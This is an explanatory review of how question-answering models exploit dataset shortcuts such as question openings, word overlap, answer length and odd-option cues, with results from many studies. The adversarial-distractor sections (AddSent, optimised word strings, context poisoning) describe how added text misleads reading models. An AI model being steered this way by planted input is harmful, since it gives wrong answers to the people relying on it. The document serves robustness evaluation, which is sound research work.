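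Questions might also be hard only because they have no proper answer. To check this, Sugawara and colleagues labelled 30 easy and 30 hard questions from each dataset, 720 in all, without knowing which were easy and which were hard. Every SQuAD question in the sample had an answer in its passage. Four of the hard SQuAD questions and one of the easy ones were ambiguous, so the model may have lost marks for some reasonable answers. But in ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, 30% of the hard sample and 3% of the easy sample could not be answered from the text supplied. In QAngaroo, 43% of the hard sample and 33% of the easy sample were unanswerable.

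The labels also recorded what a reader has to do to answer each valid question. In SQuAD, matching words was enough for 59% of the easy questions and 22% of the hard ones, while outside knowledge was required for 23% of the easy questions and 48% of the hard ones. Both tendencies appeared in 10 of the 12 datasets. The split therefore does separate simpler questions from more demanding ones, even if the gap in scores exaggerates the difference.

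Questions like the *Spectre* one were fairly uncommon. The passage contained a single candidate answer for seven of the 30 easy SQuAD questions and three of the 30 hard ones. Weighting these shares by the size of the two subsets gives about 21% of the dataset. This is close to the 22.4% that BiDAF could answer from the first two words, but the samples are small, and the questions with one candidate may not be the ones BiDAF answered. When there are several candidates, the model can still guess, or it can choose one that appears in a typical context, such as a date after "in".

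Sugawara and colleagues warn against discarding the easy questions and using the hard ones as a new test, since this could create new biases. For example, the answer to a hard question is never in the sentence most similar to the question, so a model could learn to avoid that sentence. Methods for VQA-CP exploited its reversed priors in a similar way. Sugawara and colleagues instead recommend considering the two heuristics when collecting questions.

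### Search queries and the first word

Sen and Saffari (2020), in *What do Models Learn from Question Answering Datasets?*, repeated the experiment with BERT. They trained a separate model on each of five datasets, using full questions, and then tested it with the first half of each question, the first word, or no question at all (F1 scores):

| Dataset | No question | First word | First half | Full question |
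|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 32.7 | 50.3 | 61.4 | 73.5 |
| TriviaQA | 30.4 | 31.8 | 45.8 | 58.7 |
| NewsQA | 13.4 | 26.3 | 43.6 | 60.1 |
| QuAC | 20.2 | 22.4 | 25.2 | 33.3 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 49.5 | 22.8 | 36.4 | 75.6 |

BERT did better on SQuAD 2.0 with no question than with half of one because about half of the questions have no answer in the paragraph, and a model gets full marks for indicating this. A program that always returned "no answer" would score about 50. BERT got many more of the unanswerable items right without a question, whereas with "who" or "when" as input it was more likely to pick out a name or a date and lose those marks.

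The other datasets also include unanswerable questions, so a high score from the first word alone can be misleading. On QuAC, BERT kept two thirds of its score with only the first word, but it did almost as well with no question. Even with the full question, it scored only 20.3 on the questions that had an answer, partly because Sen and Saffari left out the earlier turns of the conversation, so much of its total score must come from correct "no answer" replies.

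Subtracting the score with no question from the score with one word better shows what the first word contributes. The first word adds 17.6 points on Natural Questions, 12.9 on NewsQA, and about 2 or less on TriviaQA and QuAC. The subtraction is meaningless for SQuAD 2.0 because of its unanswerable questions.

To see how far answer types alone could go, Sen and Saffari wrote a simple program that uses software for recognising names and dates. If the question begins with "who", the program returns the first person mentioned in the passage. For "when" it returns the first date, for "where" the first location, and for "what" the first organisation, event or work of art. They compared it with a program that ignores the question and always returns the first person (F1 scores):

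| Dataset | First entity of the type suggested by the first word | First person |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 30.0 | 26.7 |
| TriviaQA | 25.2 | 8.9 |
| Natural Questions | 35.9 | 24.1 |
| QuAC | 17.2 | 6.0 |
| NewsQA | 11.3 | 8.8 |

On every dataset except NewsQA, the first program scored between 40% and 52% of what BERT scored with the full question. On SQuAD 2.0, though, using the first word scored only 3.3 points higher than always naming a person. Both programs may have gained points there by returning nothing when a paragraph contained no suitable entity and the question happened to be unanswerable. The 11.8-point gain on Natural Questions is better evidence that the first word was useful.

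BERT thus had both its highest one-word score and its largest gain over no question on Natural Questions, even though that dataset's questions are real search queries. The earlier BiDAF results are similar. With only the first word, BiDAF kept 60% of its score on MS MARCO, which also consists of search queries. That was a larger share than on any other dataset in that table except QAngaroo. However, MS MARCO's queries are short and may begin with a more specific word than "who" or "when".

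Crowdworkers' phrasing therefore can't be the only cause of the answer-type shortcut, since people who aren't paid to write questions also ask "when" if they want to know a date. How researchers prepare the data also matters. Natural Questions selected queries partly by their openings, favouring "who", "when" and "where", which narrow the answer more than "what" does. Sen and Saffari then gave BERT only the paragraph that an annotator had already chosen as relevant. These paragraphs averaged 96 words, and a whole Wikipedia page would usually mention many more people and dates. NewsQA's articles average 709 words, and its first-word score is much lower.

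Sen and Saffari also found that negated openings in SQuAD 2.0 are an annotation artifact in the strict sense. In the training set, 85% of questions containing "n't" and 89% of those containing "never" were unanswerable. Crowdworkers seem to have used negation as an easy way to write unanswerable questions. When Sen and Saffari negated every test question, turning "Who was the Norse leader" into "Who wasn't the Norse leader", the SQuAD 2.0 model almost never gave the original answer (F1 against the original answers was 2.0), while the Natural Questions model usually did (68.9). The SQuAD 2.0 model could have learned to return "no answer" whenever a question contained negation.

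### Openings that settle the answer early

Models that answer questions about images can also reach their final answer before the end of the question. Agrawal, Batra and Parikh (2016), in *Analyzing the Behavior of Visual Question Answering Models*, gave three models the image and a growing part of the question, from left to right. Halfway through the question, the winner of the 2016 competition already gave its final answer to 45% of the questions, and its accuracy was 67% of what it was with the full question. The other two models already gave their final answer to 40% and 49% of the questions, and reached 68% and 74% of their full-question accuracy.

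Given only the first word of "How many different directions are the benches facing?", a model answered "yes". After "How many", it switched to "2" and kept that answer through the full question, although the correct answer was 3. On yes/no questions, one of the models was as accurate after the first few words as after the whole question. The frequency of each answer after a given opening probably explains this better than the type of answer the opening calls for, since "Is there a" allows both "yes" and "no" but makes "yes" much more likely.

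An early answer can be reasonable. For "What type of surface is the man standing on?", the model predicted "umbrellas", "shadow" and "kite" before settling on the correct answer, "grass", at the word "surface". By then it had most of the information it needed.

For SQuAD, Wu, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Integrated Triaging for Fast Reading Comprehension*, show which openings go with a confident answer. They built a model that makes a first attempt after a few layers of processing and stops there if it is confident enough. They then counted trigrams at the start of the 10% of questions with the highest confidence and at the start of the questions on which the model was hesitant. They reduced verbs to their base form, so "what is the" in this table includes "what was the":

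| Opening | Confident questions | Hesitant questions |
|---|---|---|
| "what is the" | 171 | 190 |
| "in what year" | 98 | 7 or fewer |
| "who is the" | 70 | 11 |
| "when is the" | 69 | 11 |
| "what did the" | 8 | 55 |
| "what type of" | 7 or fewer | 51 |
| "how did the" | 7 or fewer | 24 |

The most common opening, "what is the", tops both the confident and the hesitant lists, so it reveals almost nothing about difficulty. "In what year" is less common but specifies the form of the answer exactly. The counts measure the model's confidence, not its accuracy, though the model matched human performance on the 60% of answers it was most confident about. The counts also reflect the small number of articles in the test data, since "what did Luther" and "what did Tesla" are on the hesitant list.

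### Whether models use the shortcut when they have the whole question

All these experiments used older models, from the second half of the 2010s. BERT, the strongest of them, had 110 million parameters in the version that Sen and Saffari used. With any model, cutting questions short shows which ones it can answer from the opening, but not whether it relies on the opening when it has the full question. Given all of the *Spectre* question, a model could instead find the right sentence by looking for "hackers" and "Sony".

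Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, tested this with full questions. They took ten models trained on SQuAD, including some of the most downloaded on Hugging Face, and divided the test questions by whether the answer was the first entity in the passage that matched the question word. A model that relied on this shortcut should do much worse when the answer was not the first match. Accuracy on those questions was only 1.1% to 3.7% lower in relative terms, with the largest drop for BERT. These are minimum estimates, so the real effect may be larger, but they suggest that the models made little use of the shortcut when they had the full question. The high scores on truncated questions are therefore mainly evidence that many items in SQuAD and Natural Questions cannot distinguish a model that uses the whole question from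 one that doesn't.

### Truncated questions and memorised benchmarks

In 2025 and 2026, researchers have used truncated questions mainly to test whether a language model has memorised a benchmark. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, and let them continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the missing text exactly for 54.6% of the problems and answered 53.6% correctly. Llama3.1-8B, a model of similar size, reproduced the text for 3.8% and answered 2.4% correctly. On a newer set of problems, Qwen's scores fell to 0% and 2%.

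The answer-type shortcut can't explain this. One of the truncated problems read "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". The answer must be a number, but there is no passage to supply candidates, and the sentence could continue in many ways. Qwen2.5-7B, a related model, completed it with the original condition, that 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power, and gave the correct answer, 7. The problem was probably in its training data. The opening helps here by identifying a specific problem, rather than by narrowing the choice within a passage as "when" does in the *Spectre* question.

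A model can sometimes complete a problem it has never seen because the ending is predictable. Anand (2026), in *How Much Is Left Matters*, tested seven models on 60 recent competition problems, half of them newer than all the models. Given the first 80% of a problem, the models reproduced the rest exactly in 8.6% of cases, often because only a short request such as "Find m+n" remained. They never did so when given 40% or 60%. The result for Qwen at 60% therefore holds up, and Anand recommends withholding at least as much text as in that test.

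The test can also miss memorised problems. Anand included a model that developers had made by further training Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and it reproduced only 2.6% of MATH-500 from the same 60%. The extra training may have removed the exact wording but left the benefit of having seen the problems, though Anand does not claim to have proved this. The test is even less informative when models don't attempt it. *KMMMU* (2026), a benchmark of Korean exam questions with images, gave three leading models the first 35% of its longer questions and found no strong evidence of memorisation, but the models often made no attempt to continue the text faithfully.

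To separate memorisation from shortcuts, researchers can write new items in the style of an old benchmark. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, did this for natural language inference, removing words by class instead of cutting off the end. They measured how much of its above-chance accuracy a model retained:

R = 100 × (accuracy with words removed − chance) / (accuracy on the full text − chance)

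Researchers tested eight language models on 368 new items that none of them could have seen. When the researchers removed all the nouns, the models retained 50 to 75% on items written in the style of MultiNLI and 37 to 57% on items written without its best-known cues. Memorisation can't explain this difference, because both sets of items were new. When the researchers kept only nouns and verbs, which removed words such as "not", all seven models they tested this way retained more on the items without those cues.

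The same study shows that a current model may also need less of the input because its training covered the subject. On yes/no questions from BioASQ, a biomedical dataset, models given the question without the supporting text kept 64 to 89% of their above-chance performance. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis found no sign that the models had memorised these questions, and a classifier that used only the questions did no better than always giving the most common answer.

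## Word overlap between question and passage

The first word of a question narrows down the type of answer, and the remaining words help a model find where in the passage to look. In datasets like SQuAD, many of those remaining words come from the passage. A worker who writes with the paragraph on screen has to refer to the people, places and things in it, and many of them have only one name. The worker who asked about precipitation had no ordinary synonym for "ice crystals". Rewording the rest of the question takes time, and a loose synonym can change the question's meaning. Reminders to paraphrase, like those in SQuAD and CoQA, don't remove these difficulties.

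Word overlap is the share of a question's words that also occur in the passage or in one of its sentences. The version below leaves out common words such as "the" and "did" and treats "destroy" and "destroyed" as the same word:

overlap(question, sentence) = (content words of the question that occur in the sentence) / (content words of the question)

A model can combine overlap with answer type in a simple rule. It finds the sentence with the highest overlap, then returns the phrase in it that fits the question word. Suppose a model is given this invented passage: "The stone bridge opened in 1931. A flood destroyed its eastern arch in 1952. The town finished the repairs in 1958." The question is "When did a flood destroy the eastern arch?" The passage contains three dates, so a model that uses only the word "when" has a one-in-three chance of answering correctly. But only the second sentence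 shares any of the question's content words, so the rule returns the correct answer, 1952.

To make the rule fail, one can add a sentence about another flood and reword the sentence with the answer:

| Sentence | Question words it contains | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| "A flood destroyed its eastern arch in 1952." (original) | flood, destroy, eastern, arch | 4 of 4 |
| "A flood destroyed the western arch in 1940." (added) | flood, destroy, arch | 3 of 4 |
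| "The river rose and swept the eastern arch away in 1952." (reworded) | eastern, arch | 2 of 4 |

The added sentence alone does not change the rule's answer, because the original sentence still has a higher overlap with the question. Once the reworded sentence replaces the original, the rule returns 1940, although a person would still answer 1952.

### A system built on the two cues

In *Making Neural QA as Simple as Possible but not Simpler*, Weissenborn, Wiese and Seiffe (2017) designed two systems around this rule. One of their examples is the question "When did building activity occur on St. Kazimierz Church?" The passage describes building activity in general and then lists two palaces and the church, each followed by its dates. A reader has to work out that the dates refer to construction, but a program can answer by taking the dates next to the church's name.

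The simpler system scored every stretch of up to ten words in the passage by adding two scores, one for how well the stretch fitted the expected type of answer and one for how many question words occurred within 5, 10 and 20 words on either side. It reached an F1 of 56.2 on SQuAD's development questions. The second system, FastQA, used a recurrent network, which processes words in order. For each word in the passage, the network also received two numbers indicating whether that word, or a similar one, occurred in the question. FastQA reached an F1 of 77.1 on the test questions, close to the 77.9 of the best single model on the SQuAD leaderboard at the end of 2016.

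The simplest of those numbers is 1 for a word that occurs in the question and 0 for any other. Adding it raised the score of a basic version of the network from 58.2 to 71.8. Not all of this gain comes from a shortcut, because without the numbers the network had to process the whole passage before it received any information about the question. A careful reader would also do badly under that condition.

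Weissenborn and colleagues then checked a sample of FastQA's answers by hand. The rule could account for 44 of 50 correct answers and 35 of 55 mistakes. For example, FastQA got the date of Fresno's record low temperature wrong in a passage that also gave the date of the record high. They conclude that FastQA, and probably its competitors, mostly learned the rule. The mistakes are better evidence for this than the correct answers, because someone who understood the passage would give most of the same correct answers. The 20-point gap between the two systems shows that matching words and types, with little regard for word order, was not enough to compete with the best models.

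### Adding a misleading sentence

Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, tested 16 published models by adding a sentence to the end of SQuAD paragraphs. Their method, AddSent, builds this sentence from the question. For "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?", it changed "ABC" to "NBC" and "domestic" to "foreign", then combined the result with a fake answer to produce "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution." Crowdworkers corrected the grammar, and others removed any sentence that answered the question. This left up to five versions of each sentence, and AddSent used the one that led the model to its worst answer. In a second test, AddOneSent, Jia and Liang chose a version at random.

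These are the average F1 scores on 1,000 questions for the models, with scores for people on the same tests:

| | Original paragraph | AddOneSent | AddSent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 models | 75.4 | 46.6 | 36.4 |
| People | 92.6 | 89.2 | 79.5 |

AddSent lowered the models' average by 39 points, but about 10 of those points come from choosing the worst of several versions. People also lose points that way, because anyone who answers a question several times is more likely to get it wrong at least once.

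Several details point to overlap as a cause. When the four models that Jia and Liang studied most closely switched from a right answer to a wrong one, the new answer came from the added sentence 96.6% of the time. The models did better on short questions, where changing one word removes a larger share of the overlap. They also did better when the original passage closely matched the question, as in the bridge example before the rewording. Of the questions that one model still got right, 41.5% shared a four-word sequence with the original passage, compared with 21.0% of those it now got wrong. *Did the Model Understand the Question?* (2018) examined a newer model on 100 AddSent examples and found that the added sentence did not mislead the model when it lacked a content word that strongly influenced the model's answer.

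Word overlap made models much easier to mislead, but it was not their only weakness. Jia and Liang also added strings of ten words to passages, chosen by trial and error to mislead each model. Strings made only of common English words reduced the average score of four models from 75.7 to 46.1. When the strings could also include words from the question, the average fell to 6.7.

The drop under AddSent measures how badly overlap can mislead a model. Like the drop on VQA-CP, it doesn't measure how much the shortcut added to the original score. A model might follow overlap whenever it offers a clue, but be able to answer 65% of questions from their meaning when it doesn't. If that model scores 75% on ordinary paragraphs, overlap has added 10 points, yet a misleading sentence in every paragraph could still reduce its score to almost nothing.

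Training on such sentences helps, at least on the same test. Jia and Liang retrained BiDAF with AddSent-style sentences in its training paragraphs, and its score on AddSent rose from 34.8 to 70.4. But when they moved the added sentence to the beginning of the paragraph and used different fake answers, the retrained model scored only 39.2. It had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and the usual fake answers. This is a reason for caution about later results on AddSent, such as those in *Adversarial Question Answering Robustness* (Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh, 2026). Its best result with small ELECTRA models trained partly on adversarial examples was an exact match of 89.89% on AddSent and 90.73% on SQuAD.

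### Questions meant to need two paragraphs

Workers wrote HotpotQA's questions to require facts from two paragraphs, so finding one sentence similar to the question should not be enough to answer it. In the dataset's standard setting, a model receives the two paragraphs the worker used and eight distractors whose wording resembles the question.

One question asks for the former name of the animal that a Congolese nature reserve protects. The question comes with ten paragraphs, including one on the reserve, which protects bonobos, and one on the bonobo, which people used to call the pygmy chimpanzee. Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019) point out in *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning* that only one of the ten paragraphs is about an animal, so a model can find the former name without using the paragraph on the reserve.

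To see how often this works, they trained BERT to read each paragraph separately and return the answer from the most promising one. Although the model could not combine facts from different paragraphs, it scored 67.08 F1, compared with 69.76 for the best model on the leaderboard at the time. On 200 questions that link two paragraphs through a shared person or thing, graduate students scored 87.37 when given all ten paragraphs, and others still scored 82.06 without the paragraph that provides the link.

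Min and colleagues sorted 100 such questions by hand. Only 27 required both paragraphs. Another 35 were easy because the distractors were weak, usually leaving only one candidate of the right type. In 26, part of the question was redundant. One asks about an industrialist who founded Kaiser Ventures and became known as the father of modern American shipbuilding. Since the company had one founder, a model can match its name and ignore the rest. Eight questions asked for a single fact, and the other four had faulty or ambiguous answers.

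Overlap therefore explains some of HotpotQA's easy questions, but the type of answer explains more. This may be partly because all eight distractors resemble the question, which makes shared words less useful for telling the right paragraph from the wrong ones.

Min and colleagues replaced the distractors with paragraphs that their model found especially misleading. Its score fell to 46.84, but recovered to 60.10 after retraining on similar distractors. The score was much lower (38.40) when a search program had to find the paragraphs in Wikipedia. Overlap was a hindrance here because the program searched for paragraphs with wording similar to the question's. The question about the nature reserve never mentions bonobos, so the program missed the paragraph with the answer.

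The single-paragraph model shows that a model *can* answer without connecting facts. Trivedi et al. (2020), in *Is Multihop QA in DiRe Condition?*, estimated how much of the score of ordinary models, which read all ten paragraphs, could come from answering this way. For a question such as which country became independent when the Cold War started, they removed one of the two necessary paragraphs and recorded the model's answer and confidence, then put it back and removed the other. If the more confident of the two answers was right, the model had not needed to connect the paragraphs.

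By this estimate, only 17.5 of the 71.9 F1 points scored by XLNet, a 2019 language model, required connecting facts. A much simpler earlier model scored about as many points that way, so most of the apparent progress between the two came from getting better at answering without connecting facts.

The estimate could be too low, since a model that can manage without a paragraph may still use it when it is there. Trivedi and colleagues also acknowledge that their test penalises a model for facts it has already learned. A model that has learned the date of India's independence might connect it with the start of the Cold War even with India's paragraph missing.

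They also changed the dataset so that a model gets credit for an answer only if it also recognises when a necessary paragraph is missing. This lowered the score that XLNet could reach without connecting facts from 59.8 to 40.7.

### Why models learn to match words early

In *Why Machine Reading Comprehension Models Learn Shortcuts?*, Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2021) built pairs of easy and hard items from SQuAD questions that shared more than 75% of their content words with the answer sentence. They translated that sentence from English to German, then to Chinese and back to English, and kept the new version if its overlap with the question was at most 25%. The easy item contained both the original sentence and the new version, while the hard item contained only the new version.

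BERT learned the easy versions of the questions in fewer training steps and with fewer of its internal units. For the question "Why do these defections occur?", it answered the easy version after 380 steps and the hard one after 630. However, the translation had turned "defections" into "errors", so the hard version was partly just a bad paraphrase. Such mistakes were not very common. Lai and colleagues found that 76 of 80 questions they checked, including some from a second set, were still answerable.

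In their explanation, each training step adjusts a model's parameters in the direction that reduces its errors fastest. Early in training, matching words corrects many errors at once. If it works for most of the training questions, few errors remain from which the model could learn anything harder. When 90% of the training questions were easy, the gap between scores on easy and hard test questions generally stayed wide. The paper gives more exact figures for the answer-type shortcut, which was tested separately. BiDAF scored 69 on hard questions after training on hard questions alone, but 55 when 90% of its training questions were easy.

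Models may learn other shortcuts sooner than word matching. In *Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?*, Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022) trained BERT and a similar model, RoBERTa, on questions from SQuAD and Natural Questions that any of three shortcuts could solve. In these questions, the answer was in the passage's first sentence, that sentence shared the longest run of words with the question, and the answer was the only phrase of its type. They then tested the models on questions where only one shortcut worked. Both models did best when the answer was in the first sentence, so position was easier to learn than word matching.

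On multiple-choice questions, the models at first favoured the option that shared the most words with the passage and question, but later in training they relied more on a word that was unusually common in right answers. Shinoda and colleagues suggest that the models' design lets them compare words from the start, whereas they need hundreds of training steps to learn which words go with right answers in a given dataset.

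Word matching was also hard to unlearn. When 70% of the training questions had their answer outside the first sentence, BERT did equally well on SQuAD questions with the answer inside and outside it. When the mix was varied for word matching instead, BERT did better on questions that the shortcut could solve at almost every mix. Shinoda and colleagues conclude that adding counterexamples is not enough. However, a question that repeats the passage's wording may be easier for any reader, so some gap could remain even in a model that doesn't use the shortcut.

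### When the question writer has not seen the text

Hiding the passage from the question writer should reduce overlap, but it can't remove it. Someone who wants to know about St. Kazimierz Church still has to name it. In Natural Questions, the search engine also adds some overlap, because it tends to find pages that contain the words of the query.

Weissenborn and colleagues also tested both their systems on NewsQA, whose question writers saw only a headline and summary points. On the development questions, the simpler system scored 37.6 and FastQA 56.4. Using the two cues alone, the simpler system therefore reached 67% of FastQA's score, compared with 74% on SQuAD. This fits Trischler and colleagues' finding that matching words was enough to answer somewhat fewer questions in NewsQA than in SQuAD. But most of the difference could be explained just by the simpler system's inability to return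 answers longer than ten words, which limited it to about 87% of NewsQA's answers and 95% of SQuAD's.

For Natural Questions, Shinoda and colleagues measured how easily a model learns from questions that only one shortcut can solve. Their measure, description length, is the number of bits needed to encode the answers when a model predicts them and learns as it goes. A lower number means that the task is easier to learn. These are the results for BERT, in thousands of bits:

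| Shortcut that works | SQuAD | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Answer in the first sentence | 4.65 | 6.28 |
| Word matching | 4.94 | 12.24 |
| Answer type | 5.75 | 11.76 |

The two columns come from sets of different sizes, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful. In SQuAD, word matching was almost as easy to learn as position, but in Natural Questions it took about twice as many bits as position. This fits the idea that people who can't see the passage give weaker clues through their wording. But the answer-type shortcut shows a similar change, so position may simply be an unusually easy clue in Natural Questions.

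### Tests of current language models

Researchers have tested recent language models on questions that share almost no words with the passage and on questions with distractors that resemble the right passage. Most of these models are small or more than a year old, so the results may not apply to the strongest models of late 2026.

NoLiMa, short for "No Literal Matching", hides one relevant sentence in a long text and asks a question that shares almost no words with it. In an example from *Tagging-Augmented Generation* (2025), the sentence reveals that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question asks which character has been to Dresden. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) reports the accuracy of two small models on NoLiMa and on QA-1, a more conventional question-answering task. The lengths are in tokens, the pieces of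 words that a model processes:

| Model | Task | 4,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | NoLiMa | 36.7% | 17.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | QA-1 | 86.4% | 77.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | NoLiMa | 30.6% | 4.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | QA-1 | 85.2% | 75.4% |

Both models did far worse without shared words, especially in longer texts. But the tasks also differ in other ways. For example, answering the question about Yuki also requires knowing that the Semper Opera House is in Dresden.

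Distractors that resemble the right passage don't always reduce accuracy. Gupta, Liu and Zou (2026), in *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models*, gave five open models, with 4 to 14 billion parameters, a problem surrounded by others that were either similar to it or clearly different. Similar distractors reduced average accuracy in mathematics and especially in analogies, where they suggested a competing operation or rule. They did not reduce it on questions about chains of events, where the names identified the right chain, so shared words led the models to it. The distractors were similar in topic or structure, so this is only an indirect test of word overlap.

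It is unclear whether larger models resist distractors better. *The Distracting Effect* (2025), a study of irrelevant passages returned by search systems, suggests that they do. However, one small model often answered even when its instructions told it to decline, so some of its apparent distraction was a failure to follow instructions. On questions that need several facts, however, *Bactrainus* (2025) found that Llama 3.1 70B's lead over the 8B version shrank to 1.4 points (58.6 F1 against 57.2) when both models received all the candidate paragraphs instead of only the relevant sentences.

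Longer texts also contain more sentences that could mislead a model. Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues (2026), in *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models*, analyse this with a simplified model of attention, the mechanism that determines how much weight a language model gives to each part of its input. If each of N distractors independently has a probability q of leaving enough attention for the right sentence, and the model cannot answer without that attention, then

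accuracy ≤ qᴺ

With q = 0.99, the limit is 99% for one distractor and 37% for 100. Real distractors are not independent, and a model has many attention mechanisms working together, so the formula illustrates the problem but does not predict scores. The limit depends on how many distractors can compete with the right sentence, and that number may be small even in a long text. In an experiment with three language models, Ghaffari and colleagues kept the text's length fixed and varied the distractors. Of the kinds they tried, those in the same format as the right sentence reduced accuracy most.

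## Answer length, negation and other clues in the answer options

In a multiple-choice dataset, a model can sometimes find the right answer without using the passage or even the question, because right and wrong options tend to differ in style. A right answer may need a detail or a qualification to make it true, while a distractor only has to be false and plausible. The writer also needs several distractors for every question. Suppose a worker asks why a town closed its bridge. The right answer might be "Because engineers had found cracks in two of the supports", and the distractors "Because of a flood", "Because it was old" and "To save money". A model that always picks the longest option would get this question right.

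### Right and wrong endings by the same writer

The story cloze task, a 2016 test of common sense, gives a model four sentences of a story and two possible endings. In one story, John acts silly to impress a girl at work, she tells him to grow up, and he confesses that he wants her to like him. In the right ending, she finds this charming and gives him a second chance. The wrong ending is "John was happy about being rejected." Workers on Mechanical Turk wrote the endings, and the same person wrote both endings in each pair, so differences between writers could not reveal which ending was right. Both endings also had to make sense on their own.

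Schwartz, Sap and colleagues (2017), in *The Effect of Different Writing Tasks on Linguistic Style*, trained a simple classifier on the endings without the stories. It used the number of words, short word sequences and four-character sequences. To exclude subject matter, the researchers replaced nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs in the word sequences with their parts of speech. The classifier labelled 64.5% of single endings correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. It chose correctly between paired endings 72.4% of the time, because it could rely on whichever ending it classified with more confidence. This was within 2.3 points of the best published system. Adding scores from a language model that did read the stories raised accuracy to only 75.2%.

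Length was a minor clue here, since right endings averaged 8.75 words and wrong ones 8.47. A classifier using only character sequences scored 63.9% on single endings. Wrong endings more often began with a name and used words such as "hates", while right endings contained more adjectives and more uses of "and". Schwartz and colleagues point out that lies differ from truthful writing in some of the same ways. They suggest, but did not test, that inventing an incoherent ending puts people in a different frame of mind. Some of the difference may come from the content, because an easy way to write a wrong ending to a happy story is to have someone hate something.

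Another of their comparisons is better evidence that the task affects style. They took right endings by workers who had read someone else's four sentences and compared them with endings by people who had written the whole story. Both were good endings, but the classifier told them apart 68.5% of the time. The people who wrote whole stories wrote longer endings, averaging 11 words, and used more exclamation marks.

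Instructions to writers may reduce such differences. Writers for COPA, another test of common sense, were told to be as brief as possible and to avoid names and slang. The classifier scored just 53.2% on COPA, but it also had much less to learn from, since COPA has only 1,000 examples.

### Choosing the longest answer

Two datasets of questions about films and television show how much answer length alone can help someone guess the right answer. For *TVQA*, Lei, Yu and colleagues (2018) had Mechanical Turk workers write questions about short clips from six television series. For *MovieQA*, Tapaswi, Zhu and colleagues (2015) had annotators write questions from plot summaries. Every question in both datasets has one right answer and four wrong ones, so random guessing scores 20%.

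| | TVQA | MovieQA |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of right answers | 5.2 words | 5.6 words |
| Average length of wrong answers | 4.6 words | 5.1 words |
| Score from choosing the longest answer | 30.2% | 25.3% |
| Score from choosing the shortest answer | Not reported | 14.6% |

The TVQA result, from 7,623 questions, is about 22 standard errors above guessing, and the MovieQA result, from 1,958 questions, is about 6 above, so chance cannot explain either. In TVQA, the difference in length also depends on the question word. Right answers to "why" questions average 9.0 words and wrong ones 7.7, but for "who" questions the averages are 3.1 and 3.0. This is consistent with right answers being longer because they need qualification, since a person's name rarely needs any.

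Haste may matter too. TVQA paid workers $1.30 per clip, or about three cents per question or answer, to write seven questions with five answers each and mark the part of the clip that each question was about. MovieQA's annotators had one to two hours of training and earned an hourly wage, and choosing the longest answer helps less there. But the datasets differ in other ways, and the average difference in answer length is almost the same in both. Tapaswi and colleagues' explanation, that long, deceptive answers are hard to make up, would apply even to writers with plenty of time.

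TVQA contains clues other than length. A trained model that saw the question and the options, but neither the video nor the subtitles, scored 43.5%. People under the same conditions scored 32.6%. Lei and colleagues attribute the human score to knowledge of the series, and suggest that the model did better because it had access to the statistics of the whole dataset.

Replacing the distractors with answers to other questions would weaken the length clue but make the questions easier overall. When Lei and colleagues took distractors at random from other questions about the same series, their full model's accuracy rose from 64.7% to 91.6%, because most of these answers were irrelevant to the question. The workers' distractors were much better than random ones, even though they tended to be too short.

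### Length when the model has to find the answer

SQuAD and similar datasets have no answer options whose lengths a model could compare, but a model can still learn how long their answers usually are, which can cause errors on other data. In *Extending the Scope of Out-of-Domain*, Lyu, Foster and Graham (2022) divided the training questions in SQuAD and NewsQA into those with short and those with long answers, using the median answer length of two words. They trained BERT on samples from each group. The model trained on long answers did much better than the other on questions with long answers, and much worse on questions with short ones. Splitting the data by question or passage length made no lasting difference.

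Lyu and colleagues think each model had learned to return answers about as long as those it was trained on. But part of the effect may come from the type of question. Questions that ask for a description or explanation make up 19.9% of SQuAD's long-answer group and 12.6% of its short-answer group.

The same kind of habit can fail on a new dataset. *Exploring Language Model Generalization in Low-Resource Extractive QA* (2024) tested RoBERTa after training it mainly on SQuAD. Its answers roughly matched the reference answers in length on SQuAD but not on TechQA, which had the longest answers in the comparison. In *Unsupervised Question Answering via Answer Diversifying* (2022), a model trained only on answers such as names fell furthest behind the others when the right answer was longer than ten tokens. Like NumNet+'s failures on DROP after training only on "how many" questions, these results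 suggest gaps in the training data rather than a shortcut, since a model can't use the usual length of an answer to work out which of several dates in a passage is correct.

### The odd option in TruthfulQA

In other multiple-choice datasets, the clue is how the options relate to each other. *TruthfulQA* (2021) tests whether language models repeat common misconceptions. Its authors, not crowdworkers, wrote the questions and answers. One question asks what the song "Puff the Magic Dragon" is really about. The options are smoking weed, drug use, smoking marijuana, and the loss of innocence in children. Weed and marijuana are the same thing, so neither can be the only right answer. The three drug-related options also make the fourth, which is correct, stand out.

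Alex Turner and Mark Kurzeja drew attention to this weakness in *Gaming TruthfulQA* (2025). Turner went through 256 questions by hand and estimated that always choosing the odd one out would score 73%, compared with 22.4% for random guessing. Also ruling out options that imply other options could raise the score to 79.6%. These figures could be too high, because someone who knows the right answer may find it easier to see it as the odd one out. Turner and Kurzeja also had a language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, apply both tricks without seeing the questions, and it scored 66.6%. Knowledge may still have contributed to that score, since the options often repeat much of the question and Gemini may have recognised it.

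The option least like the others isn't always the right one. In MovieQA, choosing it scored 14.9% with one measure of similarity, while choosing the option most like the others scored 28.1%. A model that had learned from TruthfulQA to pick the least similar option would do worse than chance if it did the same on MovieQA.

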